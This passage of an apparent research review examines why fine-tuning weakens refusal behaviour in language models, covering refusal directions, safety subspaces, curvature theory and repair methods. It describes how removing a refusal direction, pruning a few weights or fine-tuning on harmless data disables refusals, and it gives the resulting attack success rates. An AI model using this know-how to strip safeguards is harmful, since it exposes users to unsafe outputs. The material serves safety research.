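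The directions also vary with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This helps explain why a single direction could seem sufficient.

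If refusals can depend on several directions, developers might train a model to have backup directions. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. In the three models it examined after training, four to six directions could each cause many refusals of harmless requests. Backups should make it harder to disable refusals by removing one direction, but fine-tuning is a harder test because it can change all of the directions at once.

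Recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps, which also complicates this view. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction. The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a measured cosine similarity of about 0.1 (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction).

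To tell the directions apart, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, and the models answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though that direction makes models refuse requests. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harmfulness signal.

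Lee and colleagues found something similar when they trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, it scored a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one at least 89% of the time, although the scores had often shifted so far that the old cutoff no longer worked. Base models with no safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as aligned models did. The ability to recognize harm therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, while safety training connects that recognition to a refusal. Fine-tuning would then need to break only that connection. *HARC* (2026) proposes training that ties the two directions more closely.

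The layout of these signals also depends on how a model learned to refuse. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways: on example answers, on answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with the preference method ORPO. The refusal directions from example answers and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal from example answers and ORPO peaked in particular layers, while the signal from reasoning rose gradually through the network.

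A narrow refusal mechanism may therefore result partly from the training method. The comparison is imperfect because ORPO used a different number of prompts from the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues also did not test whether a more spread-out signal survives later fine-tuning, which would show whether concentration makes safety fragile.

### What fine-tuning does to the refusal direction

A few studies have tracked how the refusal direction changes during fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B with LoRA on a harmless mixture of reasoning problems and Alpaca. They recalculated the direction at intervals and measured its angle to the original. It drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first epoch, and the drift was always strong in the layers near the output.

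Drift could be a side effect of whatever weakens refusals, so the researchers also tried to limit it. They recorded how far each training token's activation extended along the original direction, and added a penalty for changing that amount:

loss = ordinary loss + α · Σ | r̂ · x − r̂ · x₀ |

Here x₀ is the activation before fine-tuning, x is the current one, and the sum covers all layers and all tokens of the answer. The table gives the average attack success rate over six tests, four of which use jailbreak prompts.

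| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 28.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The models learned their reasoning task about as well with the penalty as without it. The early penalty worked better even though the researchers removed it for the rest of training, which suggests that the first updates cause much of the loss of safety. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the early penalty lowered Llama 2's rate to 12.9%, compared with 35.3% with the examples alone.

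This is the best evidence that movement along the refusal direction contributes to the loss of safety. Such movement is far from a complete explanation, because the mild penalty hardly helped Llama 3. The penalty also restrains the activations in general, and holding a random direction in place instead would show how much of the benefit comes from this general restraint.

Drift is also difficult to measure. *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out that fine-tuning might move harmful prompts away from an unchanged refusal region, or it might change the region itself. A recalculated direction may also no longer control refusals. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to update the direction during safety training. It failed because the updated direction was unstable, and often either adding it did not trigger refusals or removing it did not end them.

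Other results show that a model can stay safe while its refusal direction moves. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three harmless tasks in a row and mixed in 500 safety-related examples. In one version, they trained the model on the refusals and helpful answers in those examples. In another, they trained it to match the original model's output scores on the same text.

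On Mistral, the first version rotated the refusal direction more than the second but left the model safer. Its attack success rate ended 51.1 points below the original model's, compared with 5.4 points below for the second version. However, its refusal rate was 53.4 points higher on harmless test requests designed to resemble harmful ones. On Llama, the first version's refusals largely survived the removal of the model's own recalculated refusal direction. These results show that a stable direction is a poor measure of whether a model is still safe. They don't rule out drift as a cause of damage in ordinary fine-tuning, because training on refusals can create new refusal behavior.

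When Lee and colleagues put the original refusal direction back into the damaged Llama 3.1 8B, few refusals returned, although replacing the full activations had restored them. Editing the weights worked better. After short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, they removed the two largest directions from the weight change. The refusal rate recovered to between 76% and 100% in four models, whereas removing two random directions never brought it above 26%.

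In those runs, most of the damage lay in a very low-rank part of the weight change. This was not true after longer training. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained for eight epochs instead of three, the same repair recovered only 35% of the original refusal rate. The repair recovered none of the original refusal rate after an attack designed to spread the change over many directions.

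## Where the explanations disagree and what the tests show

The explanations disagree about whether safety has its own part of the weights, why training on harmless data weakens it, and whether fine-tuning erases it or only overrides it. Researchers tested all three points in 2025 and 2026, mostly on models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

### Can safety be separated from usefulness in the weights?

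Safe LoRA and several similar defenses rely on the idea that safety has its own part of the weights, which a developer can protect by filtering every fine-tuning update. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models.

They started from the change that alignment had made to each weight matrix, which is the aligned version minus the base version. A standard decomposition sorts such a change into perpendicular directions, from the one that accounts for most of it to the one that accounts for least. If the columns of U are the top k directions, the matrix

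P = U Uᵀ

keeps only the part of a later change that lies along them. The researchers fine-tuned the aligned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful examples. They then projected each weight change ΔW onto the alignment directions and added only PΔW to the aligned model.

Neither the harmful change nor the mathematical one lay along the alignment directions more than along random ones. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful change should have lain along them more than the mathematical one did. Keeping the alignment directions did have a larger effect than keeping random ones, but this was true of both kinds of training. When Llama 3.2 1B kept a quarter of the directions, its accuracy after mathematical training was 21% with the alignment directions and 17% with random ones. After harmful training, its harmfulness score on a scale from 1 to 5 was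 3.29 with the alignment directions and 3.05 with random ones. Alignment seems to have changed the model most in directions where any training has a strong effect.

In a more realistic test, Ponkshe and colleagues used a dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. They tried to filter out the harmful behavior and keep the mathematical ability, but filtering reduced both. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B.

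| Share of directions kept | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 61% | 1.47 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.69 |
| 75% | 68% | 1.76 |
| All (fine-tuned model) | 73% | 1.99 |

With 75% of the directions, the model had 58% of the accuracy gain and 56% of the rise in harmfulness. In the two models the researchers checked, filtering left general knowledge stable and caused few refusals of harmless requests.

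A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else, so the researchers also compared the main directions of different weight changes. The change from training on harmful data overlapped most with the change from training on mathematical data, although one would expect it to share directions with the reversal of alignment, since both make a model less safe.

These results can be true alongside those of the pruning experiments, in which deleting fewer than 3% of Llama 2's weights ended most refusals, though the two seem to conflict. Pruning selects individual matrix entries, while a direction generally mixes many rows, so a few scattered entries could matter for safety without forming a direction of their own. When the pruning study removed whole directions, it spared general ability only after subtracting whatever in them served usefulness, much as Ponkshe and colleagues would expect.

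The refusal direction is harder to reconcile with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues, because adding or removing it reliably changes whether a model refuses. They accept this but call it local control, meaning that refusals are very sensitive to one direction at a given layer of a given model. Local control does not show that the direction serves safety alone or survives further training. In their test, activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with activations from mathematics problems. But the test compared the directions that account for most of the activations' size, so it could easily miss a small one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

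### Why do harmless data damage safety?

According to the gradient-conflict account, particular harmless examples cause the loss of safety. Their gradients resemble those of harmful examples, so training on them pushes the weights away from safety. If this is correct, removing those examples should protect the model.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In their main experiment, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.2% to 75.4%. They then used two published methods to select the 100 examples with the least conflict. The rate still reached 52.7% with the first method and 66.7% with the second, compared with 76.2% for random examples in the same comparison. On a version of the model with extra safety training, the second method's low-conflict examples damaged safety more than random ones did. Conflict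 therefore affects how much safety a model loses, but the model still loses safety when the examples are chosen to minimize conflict.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning damages safety because its settings are poorly chosen. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Dolly and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Better settings, such as learning rate and batch size, cut the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.6% and slightly raised the model's usefulness score. The rate for Qwen2.5 3B fell from 63.5% to 13.3%. Jailbreak prompts still worked 48.9% of the time on the Llama model trained with better settings, down from 57.5%. The data also mattered, as fine-tuning on 50,000 examples from Orca, another harmless instruction dataset, left the attack success rate at 0.2%.

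Overly aggressive training probably explains part of what Guo and colleagues found. They used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues consider high, and Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged much more than refusals. When they trained with LoRA on 100 examples instead, the MMLU score was 68.2% and the attack success rate was only 2.4%.

But gentler training only delayed Llama's loss of safety. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 44.8%, although its MMLU score had fallen only to 65.3%. Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate was 9.1% after the same training. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised Qwen's rate from 7.3% to 63.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than five points. Something other than general damage must explain losses this uneven.

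It is puzzling that harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, because models are so large. If safety depended on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update would have only about a millionth of its squared length along them, so harmless training should barely move the model in those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this holds at first, but that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path of training toward those directions.

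Their argument relies on Fisher information, a matrix that shows in which directions a small change of the weights most alters the model's outputs:

F = E[ ∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)ᵀ ]

Here ∇log p(y | x) is a list of how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of answer y to prompt x. The average E runs over prompts that test safety and over the model's own answers to them. After a small weight change Δθ, the KL divergence between the old model and the new one on these prompts is approximately

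½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

Springer and colleagues measure lost safety by this divergence. Suppose a model has two weights, and F has the values 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5, while the same change to the second gives 0.005.

The theory has three conditions. Safety must be sensitive to only a few directions, the first fine-tuning update must be nearly orthogonal to them, and the gradient must turn toward them as the weights move. Write g for the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, H for the matrix of its second derivatives, and t for training time, which is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. The weights then move by approximately

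−t · g + (t²/2) · Hg

The first term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, so early movement along them comes from the second term and grows as t². Let γ be the size of Hg along these directions, weighted by how sensitive each one is. The weighted movement is γt²/2, and because lost safety is half its square,

lost safety ≈ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

This is the fourth-power law. Doubling the training time multiplies the predicted early loss by 2⁴, or 16.

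An invented example shows how the path bends. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy, where x is a weight that serves the task and y is one that affects safety. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first update changes only x. Once x is above zero, raising y also lowers the loss. y reaches about 0.005 at time 0.1 and about 0.02 at time 0.2. In twice the time, y has moved four times as far, and the lost safety, which is proportional to y², is 16 times as large.

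The law applies only to the start of training, and it treats training as smooth movement down the gradient, whereas real optimizers take separate, rescaled steps. The main version also assumes that the aligned model behaves exactly as its developers intended, although an appendix relaxes this. The published proof has a gap because its error term is of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the result needs a further condition.

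Computing the curvature term would have required too much computation, so Springer and colleagues did not test the law experimentally. They instead calculated an overlap score, which uses F to estimate how far the final weight change lies along the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning of two small models, the score was higher for harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for ordinary harmless data. It failed to flag 100 Alpaca examples chosen for gradient conflict, although fine-tuning on them raised Llama 3.2 3B's harmfulness score from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. Even where it does, it depends only on where the weights ended up, so it cannot show that they first moved in a safe direction and then turned.

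Wang and colleagues tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning and measured how far they had moved in the directions produced by training on harmful data. The weights moved quickly in these directions at first and then slowed, while most of the loss of safety came later. The curvature theory predicts that movement starts slowly and then speeds up. The comparison is indirect, because the experiment did not use Fisher information to find the directions.

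Researchers also disagree about whether aligned models are as sensitive as the theory requires. Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama 2's weights and found that refusals disappeared well before usefulness did, which fits the theory. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, which lowered the largest Fisher values roughly a hundredfold across most layers. By the formula, the same movement along those directions should then have done about a hundredth of the damage. But fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised this model's attack success rate from 0% to 59.6%.

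The measurement may exaggerate how insensitive the model had become, because Guo and colleagues took the prompts and refusals from the extra training data. Gradients shrink once a model is nearly certain of the next token, as Lyu and colleagues argue, and the extra training may have made the model nearly certain of those refusals.

The same problem affects Guo and colleagues' explanation of the collapse. After the harmless fine-tuning, the largest safety value in one matrix of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the route from recognizing harm to refusing fragile. But the rise could also result from lost refusals. With two possible tokens, the squared gradient with respect to the refusal token's score is (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the squared gradient rises 25-fold.

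*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers a broader explanation called elasticity. Models learn from far more data in pretraining than in alignment, and when they are trained further, they tend to keep what they learned from the larger dataset and lose what they learned from the smaller one. This would explain why models lose their safety training before their general knowledge, but not why some harmless datasets damage safety much more than others.

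### Does fine-tuning erase safety or override it?

Guo and colleagues argue that the safety training remains after fine-tuning but no longer controls the answer. They translated the activations at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose toward the last layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose more.

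They then copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, which is the score of the strongest refusal token minus that of the strongest compliant one. Only a normalization and one matrix multiplication separate that activation from the token scores, so copying it almost amounts to copying the answer and gives little evidence of where the damage began. Lee and colleagues restored refusals in a damaged Llama 3.1 8B by replacing activations about halfway through the network, although their model had been trained on harmful data.

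Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. That seems too few to teach refusal from nothing, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether a base model might learn to refuse just as quickly. They also did not report how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so some of the recovery could be indiscriminate refusal.

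Starting the answer with "I'm sorry", which requires no training, also cut the attack success rate of the model with 10,000 extra safety examples from 59.6% to 2.1%. But the prefilling experiments showed that a refusal phrase has much the same effect on base models, so this doesn't prove that any safety training survived.

The phrase worked less well on a version of Llama trained with only 256 extra safety examples, where it lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%. Qi and colleagues' recovery training also used 256 examples, but Guo and colleagues call theirs "safety augmentation samples" and don't say whether they were recovery examples. The 85.7% is therefore not clear evidence against recovery training.

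Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also conclude that safety survives. They calculated six models' losses on harmful and ordinary examples before and after fine-tuning. On harmful examples, the correlation between the losses before and after was at least 0.77 in every model and above 0.99 in four. On ordinary examples from Alpaca, it was never higher than 0.51.

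However, correlation doesn't change when every loss shifts by the same amount. If the losses on three harmful texts fell from 6, 8 and 10 to 1, 3 and 5, the correlation between the old and new losses would be 1, even though the model had become far more likely to produce all three texts. A high correlation shows that the model still ranks harmful texts in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests.

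Bach and colleagues also used this finding to build a repair method, which adjusts the fine-tuned weights to raise the loss on harmful text while limiting the effect on ordinary text. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on Dolly and then repaired this way, gave harmful answers to 3.0% of test prompts, compared with 11.0% for Safe LoRA. Because the method trains directly against harmful text, it could work whether or not the original safety training had survived.
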